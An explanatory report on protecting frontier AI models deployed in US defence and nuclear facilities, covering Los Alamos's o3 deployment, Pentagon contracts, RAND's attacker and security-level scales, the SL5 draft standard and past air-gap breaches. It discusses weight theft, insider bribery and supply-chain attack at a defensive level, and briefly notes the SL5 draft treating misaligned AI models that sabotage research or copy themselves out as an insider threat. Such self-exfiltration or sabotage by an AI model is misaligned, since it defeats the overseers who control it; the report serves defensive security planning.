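# Securing the Physical and Network Periphery of Frontier AI in Government Facilities

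## What surrounds an AI model inside a government facility?

A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Private companies develop these models, and since 2025 the United States government has run several of them inside defence and nuclear weapons facilities, in some cases on networks that carry secret information. An attacker could target the servers and files that hold the model directly, or reach them through the deployment's periphery. The periphery consists of the network links, the staff's computers, the companies that supply and service the equipment, the people allowed inside, and the building itself.

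Governments have guarded the periphery of ordinary classified computers for decades, but a frontier model changes the job somewhat. The model itself is a file worth stealing, and its developer has to keep servicing it. Users also ask it about every subject they work on, a mix of questions that few older systems handled.

### Weights and inference

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The developer trains the model by repeatedly running huge quantities of text through the program and adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. For a frontier model, this takes months on thousands of specialised chips. Nearly all of the trained model's abilities are in the weights, so anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's limits.

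Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Software splits the request into tokens (short pieces of text), turns each token into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights, layer by layer. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The request and the weights must normally be unencrypted in the memory of the same machines during this calculation. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights, so one copy can serve thousands of people at once.

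Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte, which fits on a single commercial drive. A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes. Copying the weights over a network therefore means moving roughly 300 million times as much data as copying one answer, which affects how easily a defender can notice either theft.

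### Networks, clouds and rooms

The US government classifies information as secret if its release would cause "serious damage" to national security, and as top secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage." Even with the right clearance, a person may see only the information their job requires, a rule known as need to know.

Secret and top secret information travels on classified networks, which the government keeps separate from the internet. The Pentagon's main network for secret data is SIPRNet, or SIPR, and its counterpart for top secret intelligence is JWICS. Each connects sites around the world over encrypted links. Even though these networks are separate from the internet, they still have a great many terminals, cables and staff inside them.

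The Pentagon assigns each cloud computing environment an Impact Level (IL) based on the sensitivity of the data it may hold. IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data and IL6 covers secret data. Recent announcements also use IL7, which DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes as the level for top secret and other highly sensitive information.

The most closely held intelligence also requires a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has accredited for such material. People leave their phones outside it. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. People, spare parts and storage media still have to cross it so that equipment can be installed and repaired.

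### The o3 model at Los Alamos

One well-documented case of a frontier model crossing such a gap is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 the laboratory announced that it would run OpenAI models on the Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. Researchers at the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, would share it. The plan at the time was to use o1 or a similar "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The Decoder reported that about 15,000 scientists were prospective users.

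Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos with armed security, carrying the weights of a newer model, o3, in locked metal briefcases. The article was published in April 2026, after Joshua Keating visited the laboratory that January. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so delivering the weights by hand made sense. The delivery also shows that the product of an enormous training run can be small enough to carry.

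Venado is an HPE machine with 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each pair an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, plus 920 chips that hold only processors. It is in a 44,000-square-foot hall with room for eight supercomputers. The laboratory says its uses include studying how plutonium ages and studying guardrails against biological threats. Vox describes it as a weapons simulation machine that draws on the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests. Scientists at all three laboratories type their questions at their own desktop computers, as they would with any chatbot. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, called the demand overwhelming and said, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

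Public accounts differ on whether Venado moved to a classified network before or after it began running o3. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, "after moving to a classified network earlier this year", was now running o3. This wording suggests that the move came first. The laboratory's parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, published nearly the same text, but NNSA (2025) referred to "o-series" models instead of o3. Vox reports that the model was in use for a wide range of research from May and that the machine moved to the secure network in August. Both accounts could be true if the machine moved in early August and the laboratory was only describing the situation at the end of the month. Vox's account is more specific, but no public source settles the order. The order matters to a defender because staff have to check a machine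 that changes networks for anything it picked up on the old one.

Isolating Venado cut off a number of scientific projects that were running on it. According to Vox, this is one big reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science.

### The Pentagon's deployments

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes of military AI tools. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, many heavily redacted, which The Intercept had sued to obtain. One contract covers OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher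 whom Biddle interviewed, was struck by how closely the terms tie company engineers to military engineers.

Anthropic's models reached the Pentagon's classified systems first, through the data contractor Palantir. After a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses, the department turned to other suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to deploy AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks with seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon added Oracle the same afternoon. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle chiefly run data centres, NVIDIA designs chips, OpenAI develops models, and Google does nearly all of this. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the mix of open-source suppliers and companies that keep their models private was deliberate.

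An agreement does not mean that a working system is in place. On the day of the announcement, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies were already authorised to operate on classified networks, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found no date for when users on those networks would get the models.

OpenAI is the best documented of the eight because it has published part of its terms. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), first posted on 28 February and extended on 2 March, describes a cloud-only deployment, with no models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as drones or vehicles). OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the software around the model that screens for forbidden uses, and updates its classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, and safety researchers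 with the same kind of clearance stay involved. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI chose these terms mainly to prevent autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but they also affect the periphery. Keeping the model off field hardware leaves fewer places where someone could steal the weights. But a company that updates its own filters needs a regular way to bring new software into the environment, and cleared staff to maintain it. The published terms do not name the cloud company or the data centres. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the weights are held on the government's own supercomputer.

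Most Pentagon staff use these models in less secret settings. GenAI.mil, a web portal for sensitive unclassified work at IL5, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Service members, civilian employees and contractors can all use it. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said it was intended for anybody with a Common Access Card, the department's standard smart identity card. By May 2026 the War Department counted 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of "agents" (AI programs that carry out a task in several steps). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the portal on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing.

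On 22 September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the portal and that about half a million used it nearly every day, up from some 80,000 users of any generative AI at the start of the administration. Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a weekly figure higher than Mazol's running total, which may have been out of date. By either count, more than half of the department's workforce, one of the largest in the world, can now use a frontier model from an ordinary office computer.

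The portal had not yet reached the classified networks. Mazol described a plan to extend it to SIPR, then JWICS, then the more tightly restricted special access programmes, as quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Frontier models were already in use on classified systems by other routes. In early September Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies'. He said this included all the work on Maven, Palantir's military data and targeting system, where users had both ChatGPT and Grok. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) added that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary between workspaces.

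Users complain that the portal is too limited. One official told Vincent that it has no programming interface and cannot access the official's inbox, and that twenty minutes with a commercial model at home could match four hours on government systems. The official also reported being unable to build agents, which is hard to reconcile with the department's own count. Letting a model read email, call other programs or act on a user's behalf would make it more useful, but defenders would have to guard each new connection.

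### One request, from the desk and back

Before an analyst on a secret network can ask an AI model to summarize forty reports, a guard checks the analyst's badge at the door, and an official must already have approved the room for secret work. Cleaners, electricians and repair crews enter the same space on other days, and those without a clearance need an escort.

The analyst's terminal is an endpoint, a device from which a person uses or administers a system. One company assembled it and another wrote its operating system. A local administrator installs its updates and has broad control over it. The analyst logs in with a smart card, and an identity server looks up who the card belongs to and what that person may see. The server relies on records kept by personnel staff, so errors in those records can give someone the wrong access.

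The question then passes through the building's cables and switches to a device that encrypts it before it leaves the site. Between sites, it may well travel over a telephone company's fibre. A matching device at the data centre decrypts it. This arrangement relies on the makers of these devices and the custodians of the encryption keys.

At the data centre, an application, perhaps written by an outside contractor, checks the analyst's permissions, fetches the forty reports from a document store and adds them to the question. One group of people runs the document store and another fills it. In a deployment on OpenAI's terms, the company's filters, which its engineers maintain, then screen for forbidden uses. The text then goes to the inference servers. Venado, for example, is an HPE machine with NVIDIA chips that runs an OpenAI model. The servers need steady power and cooling, so the operators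 of the electrical and water plant are part of the chain too. Grider told Vox that when he went into supercomputing, he had not expected to be "spending this much of my time thinking about power and water."

The answer returns along the same path. On the way, the application may log a copy so that auditors can later see who asked what. The answer then appears on the analyst's screen. When the analyst prints it or pastes it into a briefing, it leaves the AI system and becomes an ordinary classified document.

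A summary produced by the model depends on about ten companies: the makers of the terminal, its operating system, the network equipment and the encryption devices, the telephone company, the cloud operator, the author of the application, the server builder, the chip designer and the model's developer. Their subcontractors would make the list much longer. These companies also send new weights, software patches, revised filters and replacement parts on their own schedules, by network transfer or by hand, as at Los Alamos. Most of the people along this path never handle the weights, but several of them could still do serious harm.

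### What an adversary may want

An adversary may want to steal the model's weights, read the questions and answers, alter results, or stop the service. Public discussion of AI security tends to focus on the weights, for good reason. A rival state that copied a frontier model would gain abilities that its owner spent a fortune developing, and could remove the safeguards. The loss would be permanent because nobody can recall a copied file.

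For the government running the model, though, the weights are often the least distinctive thing in the building. The developer normally has its own copies and serves the same model, or a close relative, to paying customers elsewhere. Where the Pentagon uses an open model, anyone can download the weights, so an adversary would gain nothing by stealing them. Weights also lose value quickly. Michael defended using several suppliers by saying that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". The o3 model, whose weights needed armed guards in May 2025, was outdated well before the end of 2026.

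This argument fails when a government trains a model further on its own secrets. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so the government would have to treat a model trained on weapons records as a weapons record itself. The model would stay valuable for as long as the secrets did.

The questions users ask a model and the answers it gives exist nowhere else. An answer that summarizes forty secret reports contains their substance. A question alone can reveal which country, ship or person an agency is worried about, and a long series of questions shows what the agency does not know. The record is also small. If GenAI.mil handled 50 million exchanges in its first five months (the department says only "tens of millions") and each took five kilobytes, all the text without attached files would come to 250 gigabytes, a quarter of the size of the trillion-weight model. Defenders might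 spot a terabyte of weights leaving a network, and a cap on outgoing data would slow the theft, but neither measure would do much to protect a few pages of answers.

Altering results may be the most damaging of the four in a crisis. Someone able to change the model, its instructions, the documents it draws on or the text on its way back could make an analyst miss a warning or believe a false one, while the system appeared to work normally. The harm grows as users trust the system more. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who used to advise the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop that users need training against automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to machines. She also saw having several models as a safeguard, since users can compare their answers. Comparison helps against a fault in one model but does little if someone has altered a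 document that every model reads. One official told Vincent that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, so a tampered system in that office would handle everything the team produces.

An attacker could stop the service without obtaining any secrets, by disrupting the power supply, the cooling, a supplier or a single network link. The damage would depend on how much people rely on the system. GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users and Grider's remark about dependence suggest that reliance builds within months. Replacing a system takes about as long. Some six months after the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's models out, a tenth of the classified work still had to move. There is also little spare capacity to absorb an outage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference as Mazol that neither the department nor the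 industry that supplies it has the computing capacity it needs.

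## Which attackers must be stopped, and what do RAND's security levels require?

How much protection an AI deployment needs depends on who might attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) proposed two matching scales, which AI companies, their critics and a group drafting a security standard have since used. Operational capacity (OC) grades attackers from OC1 to OC5, and security level (SL) grades defences from SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL4 can likely withstand most OC4 attacks. The publisher, RAND (2024), is a non-profit American research organisation with a long history of defence work.

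### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues define each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The figures are rough upper limits.

| Class | People | Time and budget | What they start with | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days, $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
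| OC3, outsiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months, $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies |
| OC3, insiders | Often one | Far less money and skill | Authorised access | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year, $10 million | Legal cover and the power to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies |
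| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | The few operations that leading states care about most |

Each class can do everything that the classes below it can. The definitions apply to operations, not countries. *Securing AI Model Weights* estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of OC5 operations take place worldwide. For scale, it cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on its entire cyber effort. A single OC5 operation could cost more than that, though the spending would be spread over several years.

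OC3 combines two very different kinds of attacker, criminal gangs and employees. A gang has tools and money but no inside access, while an employee has access and perhaps little else. *Securing AI Model Weights* groups them because defending against either costs about the same, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap.

Nevo and colleagues don't say which attackers a given system has to stop. A secret network exists largely to keep information from foreign governments, and many of their intelligence agencies operate at OC4, so SL4 looks like the minimum for government facilities. Whether OC5 matters depends on the site. Venado, with its nuclear weapons work, could plausibly be one of some state's top targets. A single office that uses GenAI.mil probably isn't, although the portal as a whole might be.

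### How a score becomes a safeguard

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats, meaning harm by people with authorised access.

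From these interviews and published sources, RAND compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, distinct ways of getting closer to a model's weights. It included a vector if it found a real case, if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought a new kind of attack likely. The list has nine categories. Five concern software, passwords, access controls and the AI system itself. The other four cover isolated networks and intercepted signals, physical access, suppliers, and human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or planting people). Those four contain 18 of the 38 vectors and roughly describe the periphery.

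The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each vector in a single operation. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them. The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to try, given the cost and the risk.

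Experts commented on draft scores over several rounds and debated them at workshops, though most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. RAND set each score by judging roughly where expert opinion centred, and disregarded anyone who called an attack infeasible when documented cases existed.

These scores help decide where safeguards begin. A safeguard against a vector belongs at the lowest security level where that vector scores above 1 for the matching attacker. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so a programme for detecting insider threats starts at SL3. Attacks that read a computer's stray signals score 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, and protection against the simplest of them starts at SL4.

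Nevo and colleagues did not apply this rule mechanically. Even amateurs score 2 for planting a portable device on the premises, yet routine sweeps for unauthorised devices appear only at SL3. They adjusted the levels in consultation with the experts, partly to allow for how safeguards interact.

The cut-off at 1 also allows a fair amount of risk. An attack with a 10% chance of success scores 1. If a state tries it ten times, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *Securing AI Model Weights* acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds, but its scores are for one operation at a time, and a state that can run 100 operations a year can try many times.

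### What the scores say about buildings, suppliers and people

These are the scores for the three categories that matter most to the periphery.

| Way in | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical access** | | | | | |
| Reaching sensitive systems directly | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reaching devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
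| Evading entry controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating the physical protection of hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Break-in by armed attackers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizure of the site by military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Suppliers** | | | | | |
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code and infrastructure in its software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
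| Outside firms that hold its sensitive information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **People** | | | | | |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access the organisation itself approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Suppliers are the weakest point against an ordinary intelligence operation (OC4), which has a better than 80% chance of making progress through the equipment, services or outside code that an organisation uses. Criminal groups have nearly as good a chance. An OC5 attacker scores 5 on all five human routes. Armed attack scores lower than bribery for every class of attacker from OC3 upwards.

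Some routes are open only to states. Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for everyone up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text gives the number as eight). Seven of the nine lie in the periphery: intercepting stray signals, evading entry controls, defeating hardware protection, armed break-in, military takeover, planting job candidates and using leverage over the organisation. The other two are deliberate backdoors in access controls and reconstructing a model through its own interface. On these scores, a state differs from a criminal gang mostly in its reach into buildings, signals and staff. A facility hardened against criminals may never have had to consider most of the nine.

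The scores for reaching an air-gapped network are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 for OC1 through OC5. An ordinary intelligence operation (OC4) has a 20–40% chance of success, and a top-priority one (OC5) has a 60–80% chance. Few other attack vectors have such a large difference between OC4 and OC5.

### What each level adds outside the servers

Each security level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. Nevo and colleagues wrote the levels for five settings, including one where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises, as Los Alamos does. The table leaves out the levels' measures for servers, passwords and the model itself.

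| Level | Guarding and entry | Devices | Suppliers | Staff | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The cloud provider's own data centre security | Screen locks on idle machines | A check on the reputation of outside software | Basic training for new employees | None specified |
| SL2 | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a visitor log | Reports of lost devices, tracking of all network devices | Security reviews of vendors | Regular compulsory training, drills | None specified |
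| SL3 | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders | Routine sweeps for unauthorised devices | Supply chain as secure as the organisation, an inventory of software | Insider threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | More guards and electronic systems, a log of all access | No devices near the weights, a ban on unauthorised devices | Code audits of all device hardware, approved applications only | Stronger insider programme, occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors | Four |
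| SL5 | Much heavier guarding, supervision of everyone inside | Rigorous routine inspections, most communication disabled in hardware | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material | Eight |

SL1 and SL2 mostly require basic security practices. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The requirements become demanding at SL3, where an organisation has to assume that the attacker already has some access and must secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

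From SL4, defenders stop trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. It also words the definition of SL5 more cautiously than that of SL4. An SL4 system can "likely thwart" most attacks in the class it is meant to stop, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

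A classified building's ordinary rules on phones, clearances and escorts already cover a good part of the SL4 and SL5 measures on guarding and devices. But SL5 calls for supervision of everyone inside, including people with clearances. A government site may be no better off than a company on suppliers, because most of its equipment comes from the same commercial firms, and few of them could meet a rule that everything must come from in-house or from an extremely reliable source.

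### Why independent layers matter

A layer is any barrier an attacker has to get past, such as a guarded door, a separate network or a rule that two people must approve a transfer. Nevo and colleagues want several layers because a capable attacker will sometimes get past one. Leading states hold many "zero-days", software flaws the maker does not yet know about, and their techniques may be years ahead of public knowledge.

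Suppose, purely for illustration, that each layer stops 90% of attempts and that the layers fail independently. One layer then lets through 10% of attempts, two let through 1% (0.1 × 0.1), four let through 0.01%, and eight let through one in 100 million.

If one contractor maintains all four layers of an SL4 system, an attacker who recruits that contractor can get past all of them. If the chance of recruiting the contractor is 5%, the attacker's overall chance of success is also about 5%, roughly 500 times the nominal 0.01%. Adding four more layers that the same contractor can open would barely reduce it. The chance of recruiting the contractor may also be higher than 5%, since bribery scores 4 for an OC4 attacker.

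If two contractors maintain two layers each, and the attacker has an independent 5% chance of recruiting either one, there is a 0.25% chance of recruiting both and getting past all four layers. There is a 9.5% chance of recruiting exactly one, which leaves two layers that let through 1% of those attempts. Otherwise the attacker faces all four layers, as before. The total risk is about 0.35%, one-fourteenth of the risk with a single contractor.

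The same reasoning applies to any shared weakness. Four barriers that rely on the same identity server, building manager or brand of network equipment may amount to a single barrier. Showing that barriers are independent is harder than counting them, because an auditor would have to trace who maintains and supplies each one.

Nevo and colleagues add that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Spending more on software defences won't help if someone can bribe an administrator or find a less secure copy of the weights.

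### What the levels leave out

RAND's security levels cover only theft of model weights. RAND deliberately excluded tampering with a model, interrupting it, and misusing legitimate access to it, as well as any model whose weights are already public. The levels therefore don't address protecting a government's questions and the model's answers, or the risk that someone alters a result.

An incident at Anthropic shows that unauthorised people can use a frontier model without stealing its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key to its models. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. Anthropic contained the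 problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took any weights, so the incident was not theft by RAND's definition.

A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the government's problem. It applied the same method to the techniques that AI companies use to build better models, drawing on 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025, and listing 44 attack vectors. These techniques can often be passed on in a conversation or read off a screen, so limits on outgoing data do little to protect them. The participants repeatedly named human intelligence as the most serious threat, including employees who give things away by accident. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees. A model's answers are just as easy to pass on, so this ranking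 of threats probably suits them better than the ranking for weights. RAND now calls the levels for weights WSL and the levels for insights ISL, but most writers still use SL for weights.

The original scores describe attacks on an average technology company with SL1 security, so a guarded weapons laboratory should be harder to enter than the table implies. For vectors aimed at a particular defence, however, the experts assumed that the defence existed. The scores for attacks on air gaps and protected hardware should therefore apply better to a government site than the scores for direct physical access.

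There are also reasons to think the scores are too low. Many of the national security experts consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on publicly known cases miss these attacks. States also reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so a new operation costs them much less than an outsider would estimate.

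It is hard to say how these errors balance, because the experts disagreed most about these subjects. Their opinions varied little on software flaws and passwords, but a lot on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and intercepted signals, especially stray signals. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, so the two right-hand columns of the table, which are the most useful to a defender of the periphery, are also the least certain. The published score does not show this spread. A 3 could mean that everyone said 3, or that half the experts said 1 and half said 5.

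The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that organisations should put serious effort into reducing it, but they disagreed about how. Some held that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as sharply about limiting how fast data can leave a system, which some thought extremely useful and nearly free and others thought ineffective and very disruptive.

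Experts disagreed even more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, in which case much of the money spent on SL4 and SL5 would be wasted. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would make SL5 unattainable. Nevo and colleagues took a position in between, writing in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that reaching it would probably need help from the national security community, and that developing the missing measures might take about five years.

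### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, set out to close that gap. It brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Six members of its core team, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, in March 2026. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, among others, but note that an acknowledgment does not mean agreement with the whole document.

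The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect every company to operate at that level all the time. The draft concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings, ordering hardware and developing a vetting system, because a company that waits until it feels threatened will start too late.

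Thiergart and colleagues use RAND's OC5 attacker, which has about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public, up to $1 billion, and years to work. But they want to protect more than RAND did. Their draft covers the weights, the research behind them, and the model's inputs and outputs, and it aims to prevent tampering and interruption as well as theft. They also list misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as an insider threat, but leave specific measures against them to later versions.

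The draft is mainly meant for an AI company close to automating its own research, where most of the value lies inside the company, rather than for a government that runs someone else's model. A government site has many more ordinary users and a strong need to move the model's answers into briefings and decisions. It can also vet staff through government clearances, an advantage over companies. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for clearances and ask whether it is good enough. They also leave open whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data, and whether long-distance links between sites can withstand attack by a state.

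The draft extends NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Later versions are meant to map the Pentagon's IL6 requirements to those for SL5. *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of controls, already starts from IL6, changes some of the selections and adds new controls. An IL6 authorisation, which covers secret data, is therefore some way short of SL5. Impact Levels also grade the data, whereas security levels grade the attacker.

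RAND's levels also imply that even a well-run SCIF would not reach SL5 through its accreditation alone. At SL4, Nevo and colleagues require FedRAMP High, which is the strictest standard baseline for civilian government clouds and one part of IL6. At SL5 they ask for protection equivalent to that for top secret compartmented information, but this is only one of many requirements.

Like the task force, Nevo wants to move faster. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, again to give the government and industry the option of SL5 if it becomes strategically important.

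### What level companies reach in 2026

Public information about companies' current security levels comes mostly from the companies themselves and outside commentators, so any rating is approximate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, which would be enough to stop criminal groups and many insiders but not states. The commentary credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits the rate of outgoing data, but it does this in the network, while SL4 requires it in hardware.

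Anthropic's account fits this estimate. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its current protections and described the measures for the weights as a defence against non-state attackers. They included limits on outgoing data, control over the software on employees' devices, and approval by two people for certain actions. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, the policy sets a higher target for the industry, RAND's SL4.

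Anthropic has gone back and forth on isolated networks. Its *Previous goals* records that in May 2026 the company doubted they were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much an air gap would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. By its own account, it had not given physical security comparable attention because it put other work first. In the October update, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres, since it is now building its own. It aims to complete a strong majority of its listed security improvements by July 2027.

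Anthropic publishes more about this than most companies, which makes it easier to criticise. Outside pressure on any of the companies is limited. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but found that most such efforts remained voluntary. There is little dispute about the top level, SL5. According to the SL5 Task Force's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5, and on the present course companies will probably automate AI research before they get there.

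The companies' security level matters to governments because a frontier model usually exists in more than one place. Nevo and colleagues list less secure copies as a separate attack vector and score it 5 for both OC4 and OC5. Armed guards and a classified network at Los Alamos protect one set of o3's weights, but the developer holds others. If the developer is at about SL3, raising the government site to SL5 will make the weights little safer from a foreign state. The extra protection would still be worth having for material that exists only inside the facility.

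## How well has separation from the internet protected classified networks?

RAND's scores suggest that an air gap will stop most ordinary intelligence operations but usually fail against a top-priority one. Public evidence can test those estimates only roughly, because governments rarely admit that an outsider has got into a classified network. What has come out includes a detailed admission by the Pentagon, a famous act of sabotage in Iran and a security company's collection of cases covering 15 years. In nearly all of them, the attackers' software crossed the gap on a USB drive. (Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who leaked from classified networks, already had authorised access.)

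### The 2008 infection of Pentagon networks

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malicious code copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command, which directs American operations in that region, and spread unnoticed across classified and unclassified systems. The deputy secretary of defense, Lynn (2010), gave the first official account in *Defending a New Domain*. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

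In a talk in New York, Lynn said someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Until then, he said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", according to the Center for Homeland Defense and Security (CHDS). The separation itself had failed. Staff worked on both networks and carried files between them, and the Pentagon did not ban flash drives until November 2008. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, said in its report on Lynn's article that the department had since amended the ban.

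The worm was fairly simple. "It isn't the most capable threat, but that's the point," Lynn told reporters, as quoted in Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010). Even so, the military needed nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work to remove it in Operation Buckshot Yankee. By Lynn's count, the department had 15,000 networks and seven million computing devices, which presumably made the removal harder.

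It remains unsettled who was behind the breach and whether any secrets got out. Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* reported scepticism about Lynn's version, while press reports in 2008 had mentioned suspicions of Russian involvement. Lynn wrote that data "could be transferred" to foreign servers and that the program was "poised" to deliver military plans. He was describing an opportunity, not a known loss. If the sceptics are right about the origin, the episode is arguably more worrying for a defender, because a worm that nobody had aimed at the Pentagon would still have reached its secret systems.

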